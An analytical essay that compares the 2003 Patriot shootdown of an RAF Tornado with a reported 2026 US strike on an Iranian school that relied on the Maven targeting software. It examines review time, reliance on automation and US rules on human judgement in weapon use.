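A hospital can choose how early to send a sepsis alert, but soldiers with a missile coming towards them have only until it arrives to respond. In March 2003, the crew of a US Patriot missile battery had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what looked like an Iraqi missile. They fired and shot down a British jet returning to its base in Kuwait. In February 2026, US missiles hit an Iranian school that was listed in a record as part of a naval base. The US military had had years to correct the record but apparently never did.

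### What the Patriot crew could check

Patriot batteries track aircraft and missiles by radar and launch missiles to shoot them down. In Iraq, their main job was to stop ballistic missiles, but a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the loss of the jet and its two airmen. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The battery sent a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen didn't know about. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles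 from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew had little else to go on. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it, and the power failure might have disabled it too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, and their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

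US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (Department of Defense, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

### Why the right to refuse was worth little

The crew could have refused to fire, but refusing helps only if they can find out in time that the computer is wrong. Suppose a check through the neighbouring battery is equally likely to take anything from 45 to 165 seconds, and that a completed check catches nine out of ten mistakes.

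| Time to decide | Time a check takes | Mistakes exposed by a completed check | Mistakes the crew catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 45–165 seconds | 90% | 11% |
| 1 minute | 45–165 seconds | 100% | 13% |
| 2 minutes | 45–165 seconds | 90% | 56% |
| 1 minute | 15–45 seconds | 90% | 90% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the missing codes and radios mattered. The enemy determines how long the army has to decide, so all the army can do is make the check faster.

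A crew that can't finish the check has to guess. A clerk who blocks a payment without checking it only delays the money, but a Patriot crew that holds fire may be killed, so it would need a strong reason to doubt what the screen shows.

The number of friendly aircraft in the sky was such a reason. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. In the same period, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. They also shot down two friendly jets, the Tornado and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. Those two jets made up 18% of the 11 targets, so a hostile symbol on the screen deserved much more doubt than the error rate of about one in 20,000 flights suggests.

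The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic". It considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with so many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, fixing the identification system and sharing more information between air-defence units. A senior British commander also wanted controllers to test every aircraft's transponder after take-off and pilots to get a cockpit warning if it failed in any way.

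The transponder measures seem more valuable, because they take effect before the Patriot crew's minute to decide begins. Giving the crew more control would not have helped the Tornado much if they had still had only that minute and the same information.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during morning lessons. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Other counts are lower, but all exceed 150.

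Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* describes the building as formerly part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a fence went up between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016, and that the building later had its own entrances and a sports field.

The US campaign relied on Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven combines data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map, marks possible targets and suggests weapons for striking them. It helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

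The accounts of what went wrong come mostly from unnamed officials. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that an early military assessment put the United States at fault. Officers reportedly set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

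The target-development software also flagged some of the intelligence for rechecking. Commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, sources told CNN (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators also blamed staff cuts and too much reliance on AI (summarised in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody with that responsibility reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the same findings.

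Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers missed. The addition doesn't show that the old version malfunctioned, since users can expect software to do more than it was designed to do.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
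|---|---|
| The building had become a school years earlier | Satellite images |
| A US missile hit it | Missile fragments, video of a strike next door and a preliminary military assessment, but no public admission |
| The target record was out of date | Similar accounts from unnamed officials in several news outlets |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Staff relied on Maven to notice old data | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
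| Maven caused the mistake | Unresolved. Palantir denies it, and officials said early on that an AI error was unlikely |

An investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress. In July, the Pentagon told CNN that the investigation was continuing. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly finished for months, but the Pentagon had still not released it, according to Erfan.

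If these accounts are right, about a decade passed between the check of the building's use and the strike. Checking again just before the strike could have closed that gap, and the software apparently prompted users to do so. But the old record stayed valid unless somebody objected to it. If old records had dropped off the target list until somebody confirmed them, a commander in a hurry would not have struck the school.

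### How long could people spend on each target?

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The time available to review each target depends on how many people share the work. CSIS quotes an assessment of earlier exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The table applies both team sizes to 1,000 targets, assuming everyone works 12 hours a day and only reviews targets.

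| Who reviews the 1,000 targets | Working time per target |
|---|---|
| One commander on duty at a time approves each target | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 20 people share them | 14 minutes 24 seconds |
| 20 people share them, and three check each target separately | 4 minutes 48 seconds per person |
| 2,000 people share them | 24 hours |
| 20 people share them over the three weeks before the war | 5 hours |

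The last row shows why we can't infer hasty reviews from the pace of the strikes. Officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* The figure of 20 people comes from an exercise, not from the planning of these strikes. Reviewers may also have spent hours on difficult targets and seconds on obvious ones, or rejected many that don't appear in the total.

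More time might not have saved the school, either. The Decoder reports that people had reviewed the building several times without updating the database. A reviewer may learn more from ten minutes with a new satellite image than from five hours with an old record. At ten minutes each, comparing 1,000 targets with recent images would take about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people. The ten minutes are a guess, and some sites would need far longer, but a school with a painted sports field probably would not.

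### Does faster targeting leave room for judgement?

Some targets are worth attacking only if the attack comes quickly. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away while analysts are still comparing images, and the Patriot crews who stopped nine missiles had no time to discuss each one. Supporters of automation also expect it to protect civilians. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper arguing that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to people nearby.

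Faster software could also give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Maven project, says that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes, that was three minutes of analysis. If software cut the collecting to seven minutes, analysts could handle ten times as many targets with three minutes of analysis each, or the same number with 93 minutes each. Maven's supporters and critics disagree partly about whether commanders will choose more targets or more analysis. The tenfold rise in strikes suggests that commanders used much of the time saved to hit more targets, though extra staff or earlier preparation could also explain some of it.

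The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that after an attack, Maven can assess the damage and produce a new list of targets within minutes. Critics worry that review becomes a formality at this pace. Just Security warns that such a system could pass on an old mistake with "a false aura of analytical confidence". The people approving the target might then check it less carefully than they would a paper file.

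The case for speed is much weaker for a fixed building than for a missile in flight. Commanders may want to hit many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can respond, which could protect their own forces, but they can check those sites before the attack begins. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target (Human Rights Watch, 2026). What is feasible depends partly on the time available, and according to Just Security, that duty is hard to reconcile with the use of years-old data about a fixed site whose new use was visible in public images.

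### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule, Directive 3000.09 (last updated in 2023), requires the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require a person to control the weapon by hand, and that the US government deliberately treats "appropriate" as flexible. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the ambiguity. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or get operator input if it can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. This limits how long a weapon may act, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum time to object.

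It is also unclear how far the directive covers Maven. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software that suggests targets to people may fall outside it. But the boundary between such software and a weapon system is blurred because, according to Janes, Palantir's software can automate the steps from sensor to weapon once a person has approved the target.

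In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for human judgement into law. Systems would have to record how they selected targets, give people adequate monitoring data, and let them supervise, intervene and take manual control (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Pentagon is already preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

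The draft bill's listed requirements don't include a minimum time for review. The Patriot crew of 2003 could already supervise their system and decide not to fire, which is much of what the bill would require. The requirement for adequate monitoring data would have mattered more, because their screen showed a jet as a missile and they had no quick way to discover the error.
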